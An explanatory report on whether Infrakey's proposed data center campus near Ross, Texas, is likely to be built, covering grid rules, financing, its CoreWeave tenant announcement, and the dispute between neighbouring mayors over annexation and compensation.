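Until recently, a developer could ask for power at several sites with little money at stake and build at only one of them. Utilities then had to plan for demand that might never appear. Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, is meant to prevent this. It covers new users of at least 75 megawatts, so it would apply even to Infrakey's first 150 megawatts.

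In outline, a large user has to do the following:

1. It applies through its utility, pays at least $100,000 for an initial study, and shows that it owns or otherwise controls the site.
2. It discloses whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could replace this one, and what backup generators it plans to install.
3. Engineers study whether the lines and substations can carry the load and what upgrades they would need. ERCOT reviews the effect on the wider grid.
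4. The user puts up financial security and pays for its connection.
5. It connects, often in stages, as the utility finishes the upgrades.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas sets the detailed rules, including those for the financial security. If the security were $50,000 per megawatt, for example, Infrakey would have to put up $7.5 million for its first 150 megawatts and about $46 million for all 925. A developer without a tenant would find it much harder to risk the larger sum.

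The law also lets ERCOT order large users to switch to their backup generators or use less electricity in a power emergency. New large users must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them if it has to start cutting power to customers. These rules give people in Ross some protection against losing power so that the campus can keep running, but they don't protect them from higher bills if the grid needs expensive upgrades.

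The rules may become stricter. Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's energy agencies to further regulate the data center industry's use of the grid, and the agencies have since asked for more authority over data centers, according to the Texas Tribune's *Energy* page. Abbott has also asked companies to commit to state standards on power and water. *Governor Abbott announces data center compliance with Texas standards* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists Stack Infrastructure, Anthropic and Nightpeak Energy as having agreed in August, but not Infrakey.

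#### What Infrakey has filed and paid

Draksharam pointed to "power deposits" when Goldman asked whether the project was real, but the company hasn't published the amounts, which buyers and lenders would want to see. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw says in *Around the Grid* (2026) that legal checks in recent deals have often focused less on the land than on utility agreements, connection rights and dates for getting power.

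The clearest public record concerns plans to generate power rather than use it. ERCOT keeps a queue of proposed power plants, and Infrasure, a website that tracks energy projects, copies the entries. Infrasure's *Infrakey Waco Data Park Gas 1* shows that Infrakey applied on 21 April 2025 to connect 180 megawatts of gas turbines to a 345-kilovolt line near Elm Mott. *Infrakey Waco Data Park Gas 2* shows a second application from the same day for a lower-voltage connection with Brazos Electric, but gives no capacity.

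Both applications were still active about 13 months later, with a target of June 2027. Infrakey had not signed a connection agreement for the 180-megawatt plant. A queue entry is weak evidence that a plant will open, because developers often withdraw. It also doesn't give Infrakey the right to draw 925 megawatts from the grid, which requires a separate process.

### Solar, batteries and gas

Infrakey has asked for bids to build 15 megawatts of solar panels on the site. Panels in Central Texas average roughly a quarter of their maximum output, so these would supply about 4 megawatts, less than half a percent of what the full campus would use. Project documents that KWBU described also mention solar arrays and power plants elsewhere in Central Texas. Electricity from those would still have to reach the campus through the grid.

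Singh told New Project Media that the solar bids came in at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8 to 12 cents for gas. For a 300-megawatt phase running all year, a one-cent difference comes to about $26 million. The two prices aren't directly comparable, though, because a gas plant can run at night. Solar would need batteries or grid power then, which would add to its cost.

The batteries would store electricity, not generate it. They would charge when power was cheap and supply the campus when demand was high, which could also help the campus respond to an order from ERCOT. Running the first phase on batteries for four hours would take about 1,200 megawatt-hours of storage. Infrakey doesn't appear to have announced how large the batteries would be.

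The gas plant is the only part of the plan that could run the whole campus without the grid. It would generate up to 1,200 megawatts, more than the campus's 925. The existing gas lines near the site are too small to supply it, and Draksharam told KWBU in December 2025 that Infrakey was looking into a new 19- or 20-mile line from the Hillsboro area. To build and run the plant, the company would need that pipeline, an air permit and a large supply of turbines, so dropping the plant would make the 2027 target easier to meet.

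New Project Media described the 1.2-gigawatt proposal as scrapped, even though the MOU included it. The active applications for gas turbines don't necessarily contradict that, since they cover only 180 megawatts, or 15% of the original plan, and a company can leave an old application open. But they mean that Infrakey hadn't fully given up the option of using gas by spring 2026.

Wilson has presented the plant as a benefit to Ross, telling KWBU that it could send 300 megawatts to the grid and that residents would "never" be without power. That is roughly what the plant would have left after supplying the campus. It would help in a statewide shortage, but most of it would go to customers elsewhere, and it wouldn't restore power to a house whose line had come down in a storm. To keep Ross supplied during a wider blackout, the local utility would need equipment to separate the town from the rest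 of the grid and run it from Infrakey's plant. Neither Infrakey nor Lacy Lakeview appears to have offered to pay for that equipment.

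## Will the data center be built?

Infrakey could plausibly build part of the campus, but the full 925 megawatts is much less likely, and the 2027 target looks too early. The company owns the land, and CoreWeave has announced plans to move in. But as of 5 December 2026, Infrakey doesn't appear to have announced a construction loan, a water agreement with Waco or the start of work on any data center building.

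### How speculative development works

A speculative developer is betting that it can turn cheap land into a site that a tenant will pay for. For a data center, the process usually goes something like this:

1. The developer buys land near transmission lines, or pays for the right to buy it later.
2. It asks the utility for power and pays for studies and deposits.
3. It offers the site to possible tenants, who check the power, water and permits. This checking is called due diligence.
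4. A tenant signs a lease, often for 10 to 15 years.
5. Lenders and investors put up the construction money because they expect the rent to repay it.
6. The developer builds, usually in phases.

In practice, the steps depend on one another. Lenders want to see a lease, tenants want proof that the developer can afford to build, and the utility wants money before it reserves any power. A serious project can therefore look doubtful for a year or two.

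The developer can also sell the site at any point. Farmland with a firm supply of power is worth far more than ordinary farmland, so a developer can profit without building anything. This gives it a reason to announce big plans early, whether or not it expects to carry them out itself.

### Infrakey's record

The Texas Tribune reports that Infrakey was formed in March 2025, only eight months before the project became public. The company applied to connect gas turbines to the grid that April, so its founders had presumably started planning before they formed it. That fits Draksharam's account of scouting for sites since 2022.

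Texas Scorecard describes Infrakey as a Wyoming-based company and the campus as its "first and only project". *$10bn Data Center Project Recieves Approval in Lacy Lakeview, Texas* (Oladimeji, 2025) also reports no other project on the company's website, and Baxtel lists no operating facilities for Infrakey.

Infrakey's leaders have more experience than the company does. Both Singh and the chair, Bill Barney, have worked in data centers and telecommunications, mostly in Asia. That experience should help them design a campus and find tenants, but it's less useful for getting Texas farmland annexed or negotiating over Waco's sewers.

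Governor Greg Abbott appointed Draksharam to the Texas Commission of Licensing and Regulation in 2022. Scott Felton, then the county judge, told the Tribune that this connection gave him peace of mind that Infrakey was legitimate. The appointment is weak evidence, because a seat on a state licensing board has little to do with whether a company can finance a $10 billion campus.

The Honolulu conference where Singh and Wilson signed the memorandum was a sensible place for Infrakey to look for tenants and investors, because telecommunications companies from around the Pacific attend it. The Pacific Telecommunications Council published Infrakey's notice, which promoted Central Texas for its "land, power, and speed" and gave Draksharam's email address. The council said in a disclaimer that it doesn't endorse the claims in such notices, so publication didn't mean the council had vetted the project.

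The plan has also varied. In December 2025, Oladimeji described up to six data centers that would take four to five years to complete. The master plan shows 21 buildings, and Infrakey's deleted marketing material gave an 18-month schedule. Designs often change before a tenant commits, but these differences make it hard to tell what Infrakey intends to build.

### Curry's doubts and Infrakey's reply

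Pat Curry, the state representative, told Goldman that everything about the project "appears to be a setup, if you will, to raise money". He thought it was closer to a speculative effort to raise money and develop land than to a committed data center with customers and financing. He also said that local officials had presented key infrastructure arrangements as settled when many details weren't.

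Much of this fairly described the project in June 2026. Infrakey hadn't named a customer or reached a water agreement with Waco. Singh had told New Project Media that the company was in early talks with institutional investors and advisers about funding the first 300 megawatts with debt and equity.

But every speculative developer has to raise money, so the fundraising alone doesn't show that Infrakey never meant to build. Curry doesn't seem to have offered any other evidence. He even told Ross residents not to underestimate the people behind the project, who had bought the land and were trying to put "a very complicated puzzle together".

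Draksharam denied that the project was merely speculative, citing power deposits, engineering work and site development. The company told Goldman that it was in exclusive due diligence with a hyperscale customer. Waco's staff had met the engineers studying the sewage plan, which gives some independent support to the claim about engineering work.

Still, a developer can get this far after spending only a small fraction of a project's cost. If Infrakey paid $20,000 an acre for the farmland, for example, the site cost about $10 million, or a thousandth of $10 billion. In exclusive due diligence, the two sides typically agree not to negotiate with anyone else for a while, but either can walk away at the end.

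Draksharam had another explanation for Curry's doubts: "I think the politics kicked in." He said Curry had seemed supportive in early meetings, and noted that Curry faced a Democratic challenger in November. That may explain why Curry became more critical, but Felton, who was friendlier to the project, had also wanted proof that Infrakey could finance it.

### What CoreWeave's announcement changes

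Delahunty reported on 3 December 2026 that CoreWeave had announced plans to move into the data district. It's unclear whether CoreWeave has signed a lease, how much of the campus it would use, when it would arrive or what conditions it has set. The company doesn't appear to have issued a press release about the site. It is listed on the Nasdaq, so its securities filings may eventually contain more detail.

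CoreWeave may be the customer that Infrakey mentioned to Goldman in June. It is smaller than the usual hyperscalers, but it marketed itself as "the AI Hyperscaler" in 2025. Or Infrakey may have lost the June customer and found another.

#### How CoreWeave pays for its sites

CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company that specializes in AI chips. Such companies lease powered shells, install their own servers and rent the computing power to startups, research labs and larger businesses, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

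The servers cost so much that CoreWeave buys them with loans backed by its customers' contracts for computing power. The customers' payments help repay the loans. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the lenders, described a $2.6 billion delayed-draw loan that CoreWeave closed in August for "committed customer deployments". CoreWeave can borrow that money in stages as it needs it.

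CoreWeave was seeking a larger loan in November. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) reports an interest rate of 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark. On the full $4.3 billion, that margin alone would cost about $140 million a year, so CoreWeave has a strong reason not to buy chips for a building that isn't ready.

CoreWeave would probably also need a customer of its own before filling a building near Ross, and it's unclear whether it has one. If that customer cut its spending or preferred another site, CoreWeave might no longer need the space.

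#### Who would pay for what

CoreWeave's loans would probably cover the servers, leaving Infrakey to finance the buildings. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* (2026) shows roughly how such costs divide. The landlord in Chester, Virginia, raised $200 million, or about $7.4 million per megawatt, to fit out a facility reported as 27 megawatts, which CoreWeave leased for 12 years. Epoch AI estimates the site's total cost, including chips, at about $38 million per megawatt.

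At those rates, the first 150 megawatts beside Ross would cost about $1.1 billion for the buildings and $4.6 billion for the chips and other equipment. CoreWeave's recent loans suggest that it could raise the $4.6 billion if it had a customer. Infrakey would need about $1.4 billion for the buildings, a substation costing up to $210 million, and a sewage plant costing perhaps $62 million. Starting from bare farmland could cost more, but Infrakey would need less if it supplied only a building with power and CoreWeave paid to fit out the interior.

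A lease could make that $1.4 billion much easier to borrow. Bacudo (2026), in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*, reported on a 10-year lease for a 60-megawatt data center in Hunt County, northeast of Dallas. The average rent is $100 million a year, or about $1.7 million per megawatt. If CoreWeave paid the same for 150 megawatts, Infrakey would receive $250 million a year and could cover the $1.4 billion in under six years, before interest and running costs. (Leases differ in what the landlord provides, so the comparison is rough.)

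#### How firm is the commitment?

CoreWeave has been more specific about some of its other sites. In July 2025, it announced its "intent to commit" more than $6 billion to equip a data center in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, with an initial capacity of 100 megawatts and room to expand to 300.

A signed tenancy is a firmer commitment. eStruxture (2026), a Canadian developer, announced in May that CoreWeave had signed as the main tenant for the first phase of a 90-megawatt facility near Calgary. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, the landlord named CoreWeave as its main tenant in October 2025 and broke ground the same month. Baxtel's *CoreWeave* entry lists a long-term lease there and an expected completion date of late 2026.

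Landlords sometimes announce a lease before the tenant confirms it. Holloway (2026), in *CoreWeave Signs 15-Year Niagara Falls Lease With Blockfusion*, reported that this happened with a CoreWeave lease in New York State. The evidence for Lacy Lakeview is stronger in one way, because Delahunty attributes the plans to CoreWeave itself. But a plan to move in could mean anything from a signed lease to a letter of interest.

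The announcement weakens Curry's argument that the project has no real customer. CoreWeave already runs large campuses and has more to lose from a failed project than a company with no other sites. But CoreWeave can't make landowners join Lacy Lakeview or make Waco share its sewage. Any lease it has might also let it leave if Infrakey didn't deliver power by a certain date.

### How many announced data centers get built?

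Nobody seems to have published a reliable completion rate for announced data centers in Texas. The best evidence is indirect, and it suggests that developers will never build a large share of the projects for which they are now requesting power, at least not at the size requested.

Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that Texas has an estimated 474 gigawatts of interconnection requests. That is more than five times the 2023 peak demand on the state's main grid, which was about 85 gigawatts. Even if Texas doubled the grid's supply and gave all the new power to these projects, it could provide less than a fifth of the requested power.

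Infrakey's chance isn't necessarily one in five, because the total probably includes duplicate and inflated requests, and some projects will generate their own electricity. Infrakey is ahead of many other projects because it owns its land and has a prospective tenant, but behind those with a signed lease and a construction loan.

The Hunt County data center shows that speculative projects can succeed. Giga Energy started construction in July 2026 and announced the lease in November. But its campus, at 60 megawatts on about 30 acres, is much smaller than Infrakey's.

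DataBank's 292-acre project in Red Oak, south of Dallas, is closer in size to Infrakey's. DataBank is an established operator whose other sites include a former fallout shelter in downtown Waco. Even so, according to The Real Deal's *DataBank lands more than $1B boost for Red Oak data center megacampus* (2026), DataBank's $2 billion construction loan in April 2026 covered only the first three of eight planned buildings, and the company got another $650 million for the campus by June.

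Infrakey's campus is phased, so construction could stop after the first few buildings. This may be the most likely way for the project to fall short, since its only reported power allocation covers 150 of the 925 megawatts. The project will also compete with nearby sites for tenants. Baxtel lists a planned campus of more than 800 acres about 14 miles away in Hill County, and another near a power plant in Riesel, about 18 miles away.

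#### The state's audit

On 3 August 2026, Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid, as Texas began trying to sort the serious projects from the rest. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that the state could deny access to projects that didn't disclose their ownership, finances, and effects on water and the community.

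Reports differ on how many projects the order covers:

- TechSpot's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (2026) has the highest figure.
- Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, gives a much lower one.
- Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, reported on a survey that was part of the audit.

The largest number may cover the whole queue, and the smaller ones only projects that had advanced further. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays but that the order did not cover many other projects.

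It's unclear whether Infrakey's project is one of those 300. If it is, the company would have to give the state some of the financial information that Curry and Felton wanted. The public might not see it, but the state would be better placed than anyone in McLennan County to judge whether the project was real. In August, Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December, but the results don't appear to be public yet.

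Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* on 18 November that state regulators had resumed reviewing environmental permits. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa could slow the reviews again if she gets the moratorium she wants.

### What the project still needs

The table shows where things stood on 5 December 2026, as far as public reports show.

| Need | Status | Could Infrakey build without it? |
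|---|---|---|
| Land | Infrakey owns the 520 acres. | No |
| Annexation | Lacy Lakeview hasn't annexed the site, and no owner along the corridor has publicly agreed to join. | Yes, but Lacy Lakeview couldn't tax the campus. |
| Water | Waco hasn't announced an agreement to share its sewage. The engineering study was unfinished in May. | Not on the current plan, though a first phase with dry cooling might need little water. |
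| Power | Infrakey has a reported allocation of 150 megawatts. No final contract or completed substation has come to light. | Only with its own power plant |
| Permits | No report mentions permits for the sewage plant, a gas plant or backup generators. | No, though it may not need all of them. |
| Tenant | CoreWeave has announced plans to move in. Its terms are unclear. | In theory, but few lenders would take the risk. |
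| Money | Singh described early talks with investors. Infrakey hasn't announced a construction loan. | No |

Water and money look like the hardest problems for the first phase. A signed lease with CoreWeave would help with the money. It might also help with the water, since Waco's officials would know who was going to use the water and could ask CoreWeave to guarantee the sewage plant's running costs.

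Annexation is less urgent for Infrakey than for Lacy Lakeview, though without it the company could lose the town's help with permits and utilities.

#### Could it open in 2027?

Wilson told Goldman in June that the project "appeared to be ready to begin later this year". It was still a proposal in December. Singh aimed to have power for the first 300 megawatts by late 2027.

Giga Energy expects to finish its Hunt County data center in less than eight months, which it says is less than half the usual time. If Infrakey started in January 2027 and matched that pace, it would finish its first building around September. At a more typical pace of 16 months or longer, it would finish in May 2028 at the earliest. Infrakey would also need the power, the cooling water and CoreWeave's chips to be ready at the same time. The 2028 opening listed by Baxtel therefore seems more realistic, but it would still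 require the main agreements to be reached soon.

#### What if Infrakey sells the site?

Ross could still get a data center even if Curry is right about Infrakey's business. If Infrakey secured the power and a tenant but couldn't raise the money for construction, a larger developer with much more money and experience might buy the land and build the campus.

A later owner might not have to keep Infrakey's promises. The memorandum with Lacy Lakeview is nonbinding, and Infrakey's offer to pay for the sewage system isn't yet part of any announced contract. Lacy Lakeview and Waco could guard against this by requiring in writing, before they approve the annexation or the sewage plan, that any later owner take on the same obligations.

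## Which mayor has the better argument?

Wilson is right that Lacy Lakeview could put limits on the site that the county can't, but he overstates how certain the data center is. Jaska makes a strong case that people living beside the campus deserve a say and some of the money. But he hasn't explained where else the campus should go or how Lacy Lakeview should pay for its sewers.

Some of their disagreement is about facts, such as whether Infrakey can build without a city's help. The rest is about how much one town may ask its neighbors to put up with for its own benefit, and evidence can't settle that.

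### Wilson's case

Wilson and his city manager, Calvin Hodde, have made an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will develop the land whatever Ross wants.
2. If the land stays outside every city, the owner can build almost anything on it.
3. A city can limit noise, height and lighting, and can keep buildings away from the property's edges.
4. Ross is therefore better off if Lacy Lakeview is involved.

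Wilson calls this "tough love". He told Goldman that letting the project go ahead without a municipal partner "is doing Ross no favors".

#### Is the data center coming anyway?

Wilson's view comes partly from experience. About 15 years ago, his family lost part of its 80-acre farm to a highway widening that he opposed. The government took the land through eminent domain, its power to buy land from an unwilling owner. At the December 2025 council meeting, he told opponents that "the country tends to become the suburb", according to KWBU.

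That is a reasonable forecast for farmland near a growing city, but it doesn't show that this data center will be built. The highway is also a poor comparison, because a government can force landowners to sell so it can widen a road, but Infrakey can't force them to join Lacy Lakeview or make Waco pump sewage to the site.

If Lacy Lakeview withdrew, Infrakey would lose the town's sewage and its help with permits. It would still own the land and have a prospective tenant in CoreWeave, and it could ask Waco for ordinary water service. The project would probably take longer and cost more, and it might fail, but it would still be possible.

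Other developers can build without a city. Jean (2026) reported in *Cheyenne OK's Huge Microsoft Annexation, Rejects $50M Community Benefits Deal* that Microsoft asked Cheyenne, Wyoming, to annex 3,500 acres next to the company's existing data centers. A spokesperson said Microsoft could build under the county instead but thought the city was the better choice. But Microsoft has far more money than Infrakey and already operates in Cheyenne.

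Wilson's pig farm is an unlikely alternative. Land with high-voltage lines across it is worth more to a power company or another data center developer than to a pig farmer. The land could also continue to be used for hay and cattle for years, as it has been while Infrakey leases it out. A fair test of Wilson's argument would compare the campus with these more likely uses.

Wilson's claims are also in some tension. If Infrakey could easily build without Lacy Lakeview, it would have little reason to accept strict limits from the town, but if it badly needed the town, the town could probably stop the project by refusing. His argument works best if the town's help is valuable enough for Infrakey to accept rules but the company would still go ahead without it.

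#### What rules would apply without a city?

The campus would need state permits for some of its air pollution, wastewater and stormwater whether or not it was in a city. But those permits wouldn't normally cover a constant hum, the height of the buildings or lights shining into bedrooms. Wilson is right that a city could do more about these problems than the county could. Draksharam, Infrakey's spokesperson, described the owner's position to The Texas Tribune by saying that in Texas "property rights prevail over anything."

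McLennan County, like Lacy Lakeview, could get promises from the company. In December 2025, the county was considering its own memorandum with Infrakey, which could include infrastructure and tax incentives, according to KWBU. People in Ross and Elm Mott vote in county elections, so the county commissioners have more reason to listen to them than Lacy Lakeview's council does. But the county would probably have to offer a tax abatement in return, and Rick Tullis opposes one.

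Wilson also argues that without a town's involvement, Infrakey could build power lines, water systems and fiber connections only for itself. With a town involved, he told Goldman, the same investments could eventually support roads, utilities and fire departments across the area. But under the memorandum of understanding, Infrakey and its affiliates might get long-term rights to run these systems even with a town involved. The neighbors would benefit only if a later agreement required the company to serve them too, or to pay for public services.

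#### Would Lacy Lakeview enforce its own limits?

If the campus reached its projected value, it would make up about 94% of Lacy Lakeview's tax base, and the council would have to police the company that paid for most of its budget.

The people most likely to complain about the data center would also be unable to vote out the Lacy Lakeview council. KXXV's *Lacy Lakeview city council race heats up over proposed data center* reported that the project dominated the May 2026 race, but the city's nearest voters would be miles from the site. In most cities, some of the people who benefit from a large taxpayer also live close enough to hear it.

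Ordinary fines wouldn't help much. Texas generally caps fines for breaking a city's zoning or health rules at $2,000, though a city can treat each day as a new violation. Daily $2,000 fines would total $730,000 a year, about 0.3% of the $250 million in yearly rent that CoreWeave might pay for the first 150 megawatts. Lacy Lakeview could also ask a court to order the company to comply, but forcing part of the campus to close could hurt the town's budget.

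A city can welcome data centers and still regulate them strictly. Ken Esquibel, a Cheyenne council member, said his city's data center rules were the strictest of any city in the country and that companies still preferred the city to the county. He was defending Cheyenne's approach, so his ranking isn't independent evidence, but it's plausible that a large company would accept clear rules in return for reliable services.

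Ross couldn't enforce Lacy Lakeview's ordinances itself. It would have more protection if Infrakey signed a contract that gave Ross and the nearby homeowners the right to sue. The contract could require independent noise monitors and set a payment to each affected household for every night the noise exceeded the limit. Lacy Lakeview then wouldn't have to decide whether to punish its biggest taxpayer. Infrakey could also record the limits against the land's title so they would bind later owners.

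#### When would a partnership be better for Ross?

Suppose, for illustration, that the campus had a 50% chance of being built with Lacy Lakeview's help and a 20% chance without it. If the harm to Ross from an unregulated campus counts as 100, the expected harm without that help is 20% of 100, or 20.

With a partnership and no effective limits, the expected harm is 50. Lacy Lakeview's rules would have to reduce the harm by 60% to bring that down to 20. But if the campus had a 40% chance of being built without the town, the rules would need to reduce the harm by only 20%.

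The partnership may therefore not help Ross, even if Wilson is right about the value of rules. It would help only if the rules prevented more harm than Lacy Lakeview caused by making the campus more likely. The deal would be better for the neighbors if they received payments, or if there were a high risk of something worse being built on the land otherwise. Neither mayor has good evidence of how large these harms and risks are, but Wilson has more to prove because he is asking Ross to accept the project.

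### Jaska's case

Jaska thinks it's unfair for one town to bear the noise, traffic and industrialization while another collects the money. He told Goldman that the deal went against "love thy neighbor". He believes there are better places for the campus, and he won't accept tax money in return for his neighbors' losses.

#### Who should have a say?

It seems fair for people to have some say in a decision that could change their homes so much. Wilson's own history supports this. The US Constitution requires the government to pay owners when it takes their land for a highway. Nobody is taking the homes around Ross, so their owners have no comparable right to payment, even if some of them lose as much from the campus as Wilson's family lost to the highway.

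The best reply appeals to property rights. Infrakey bought its land, and the neighbors never owned the view across it. Jaska's family worked the fields for more than half a century, but as tenants. If every neighbor could veto how a property is used, owners would have little control, and towns would struggle to build sewage plants or other things few people want next door.

But a right to build on your own land doesn't include a right to a city's help. Infrakey wants Lacy Lakeview to annex the site and Waco to share its wastewater. Either city could refuse, or set conditions to protect Ross, without taking anything Infrakey owns. The farmers along the proposed corridor also have property rights.

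Lacy Lakeview could give neighbors a say without giving them a veto. It could publish studies of noise and runoff before signing a binding agreement, include Ross in the negotiations, and let people speak before the council votes, which it did not do in December 2025. Several speakers at that meeting asked only for more time to research the effects.

Lacy Lakeview's need for revenue makes the question harder. Jaska accepts that need, and the town's public works director told The Texas Tribune that rates would have to rise without new development. The sewer expansion alone might cost about $185 per resident a year, which is a lot for a working-class town, though probably not impossible.

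In effect, Wilson is asking people around Ross to live with the campus partly so that Lacy Lakeview's residents can avoid higher bills. Some would consider that reasonable, since many more people live in Lacy Lakeview. Others would say a town should pay for its own pipes.

#### Are there better sites?

Jaska told The Baylor Lariat that most of the site was "really good farmland". He doesn't seem to have named a specific alternative, so his claim is hard to test. A better site would have enough power and water, and fewer people living next to it. Industrial parks might suit smaller projects, but few are likely to have 520 acres free.

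Moving the campus would also move the noise and traffic. If the new site had 200 homes around it, the move would help Ross without reducing the total harm. Jaska's argument is strongest if the new site has fewer neighbors or already has suitable pipes and roads.

Sara Mynarcik, who leads the opposition, makes a more specific argument. She told the Lariat that the site lacks the infrastructure the campus needs, and that once Infrakey builds it, the area will "be an industrial park". She sees that as a reason to stop the first building. Wilson also thinks the campus could bring more development, but he considers that a benefit. He told Goldman that the project could give the whole area "a future for development that it has never had before".

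#### Should Ross refuse the money?

According to Jaska, Wilson told him that the project was going in anyway and Ross might as well get its part. Jaska gave $5 million in tax revenue as an example of the split Wilson had in mind. "I don't do business that way," Jaska told Goldman.

Wilson describes the conversation differently. He says he only told his former coach that the project appeared ready to begin later in 2026 and that "the door remained open to participate in future phases". Neither account describes a formal offer, and Lacy Lakeview doesn't appear to have published or voted on one.

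Jaska has a good reason to be careful about accepting money on other people's behalf. Ross has only about 200 residents and probably no more than about 100 homes, so at least half of the roughly 200 homes around the site must be outside Ross. Jaska doesn't represent those households, and a payment to Ross might never reach them.

But refusing to discuss money could leave Ross with the campus and no compensation. The town could negotiate an agreement that would take effect only if the campus opened and would leave Ross free to oppose the project until then. If Infrakey or Lacy Lakeview insisted on Ross's support in return, the town could refuse the deal. Jaska planned to leave office in November, so the decision may now belong to his successor.

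### Two council members who aren't convinced

Amy Gage, who won a council seat after campaigning against the plan, agrees that Lacy Lakeview has to fix its infrastructure. But she told Goldman she feared the town was "trading one group of problems for an entirely different set". She called the plan unethical and unfair to the neighbors, and asked how the mayor, city manager and council members would feel if the data center were in their own backyards.

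Her question is a useful test, but it doesn't settle the matter, because towns need highways and sewage plants even though most people wouldn't want one behind their house. A stronger test would be whether council members would accept the campus next door with the same limits and compensation they were offering Ross. So far, they have put neither in writing.

Jonathan Olvera hasn't decided how he would vote on a final deal. He told Goldman that people wrongly assumed the council didn't care about Ross and just wanted "to line our pockets". He thinks the possible revenue is too large to turn down without looking into it. That is reasonable while the agreement is nonbinding, as long as the council gets independent answers before it commits. Gage has asked which environmental experts her colleagues are meeting and who would oversee the project.

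Studying the treatment plan could also cost Lacy Lakeview money. KXXV's *Lacy Lakeview considers 'sewer mining' to help supply water* reported that the study would cost about $200,000. The company behind the proposal offered to pay if the town then let it develop the plant, but the town could have to pay if the project fell through. That would be about 3% of its yearly tax revenue.

City leaders told the council that sewer mining could help Lacy Lakeview with or without the data center. If they're right, the town would still have options if it refused Infrakey, which weakens Wilson's claim that walking away would be irresponsible. But the town would need another use for the treated water and another way to pay for the plant.

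### What could Ross and its neighbors get?

If the campus is built, money could cover some of the neighbors' losses and pay for things they need, but it can't restore the farmland or the quiet. The main options differ in who receives the money and whether anyone can enforce the promise to pay it.

#### Company donations

Donations are the easiest thing for a company to offer. Lozano Carver (2026) reported in *Data centers spend $340M to improve reputations in rural Texas* that data center companies had donated or invested more than $343 million in Texas communities. The reported total includes $3 million for a water tower in the small town of Turkey, $400,000 for upgrades to a museum in Stamford, and $10,000 for a barbecue for first responders in Medina County. It is probably too low, because companies don't make every gift public.

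Some of these gifts meet real needs. Lacy Lakeview's older water tower needs $1 million of work, so a gift like Turkey's would pay for it three times over. Suzanne Bellsnyder, who publishes two newspapers in the Texas Panhandle, told Lozano Carver that data centers were an opportunity for rural communities "living in the margin".

The drawback is that the company decides what to give and who gets it. It may also need the recipient's approval for something else. Rowan Digital Infrastructure is giving Temple $38 million for the city's water systems. *Temple council talks data center tax breaks and regulations* (Williams, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Temple was considering annexing land for Rowan's last planned data center in the area. There may be nothing improper about that, but a city that relies on a company's gifts could find it harder to bargain with the company.

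Donations may also go to the town that votes on the data center and not reach the people who live next to it. Infrakey doesn't appear to have announced any for Ross.

#### Sharing the tax revenue

A revenue-sharing agreement would give Ross a more predictable income. If Lacy Lakeview collected $50 million a year, as the company estimates, a $5 million share for Ross would be 10%. The table shows what each town would get at that percentage, assuming populations of 200 in Ross and 7,500 in Lacy Lakeview.

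| City tax in the year | Ross's 10% | Per Ross resident | Left for Lacy Lakeview | Per Lacy Lakeview resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $25,000 | $45 million | $6,000 |
| $20 million | $2 million | $10,000 | $18 million | $2,400 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $5,000 | $9 million | $1,200 |

Dividing the $50 million by population would give Ross only $1.3 million, so $5 million would be generous by that measure. Lacy Lakeview would still have nearly seven times its present tax revenue. But population is a poor guide to who would bear the noise and traffic. If the aim is to compensate people for harm, the towns should first estimate the harm and include the households in Elm Mott.

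The towns would also have to decide whether Ross gets a percentage of the campus revenue or a fixed amount. A fixed $5 million a year would protect Ross when the servers lost value, but it would take half of Lacy Lakeview's revenue from the campus in a year when that revenue was $10 million. A percentage with a guaranteed minimum would split the risk. Some of the money should come early, since trucks and dust would arrive before most of the tax revenue.

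The Texas constitution generally bars cities from giving public money away, so Lacy Lakeview couldn't just hand the money over, but it could pay for a service. If it annexed the site, it would need to provide fire protection several miles from town, and Ross already has volunteer firefighters nearby. Lacy Lakeview could contract with them for that protection, and the payments could fund new equipment. A separate agreement could cover road repairs.

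Port Washington, Wisconsin, shows how two local governments can agree before an annexation. WPR's *Port Washington council OKs annexation deal for data center* reported that the city and the surrounding Town of Port Washington approved an agreement on the same day, allowing the city to annex 1,900 acres. But towns in Wisconsin govern the land outside cities, so the town had more authority over that land than Ross has over Infrakey's site, and McLennan County is a closer equivalent to the town than Ross is.

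#### Buyouts and home-value guarantees

A guarantee against a fall in home prices would pay homeowners directly, on both sides of Ross's boundary. An independent appraiser could estimate what each home would be worth without the project. If prices fell by 10%, the payments might total about $8 million, less than two years of the $5 million annual share that Jaska described.

Infrakey could also offer to buy any of the homes for what they would be worth without the project. Buying all 200 at $400,000 each would cost $80 million, or 0.8% of the projected $10 billion. If it then resold them for 90% of what it paid, it would lose $8 million plus the costs of the sales.

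This would help people like Jared Cronin, the neighbor who expects to sell and move farther out if the campus goes ahead. It would do less for Mynarcik, whose family wants to keep its farm, or for Jaska's son, who would have no land to sell because he leases his fields. People who stayed would need noise limits or yearly payments instead.

A guarantee is useful only if the company can honor it, and Infrakey hasn't finished a data center yet. It should put the money in a separate account before construction starts, or get a bank to back the guarantee.

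#### A binding community benefit agreement

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on a project's effects, usually in return for public support. It could include the guarantees for homeowners and the rules on noise.

In June 2026, Cheyenne council member Larry Wolfe proposed an agreement with Microsoft worth $10 million a year for five years. He also wanted as many as 40 conditions on matters such as traffic, noise, wildlife and affordable housing. The council rejected the proposal eight to three and moved the annexation forward. Cheyenne's mayor, Patrick Collins, had called the idea "extortion".

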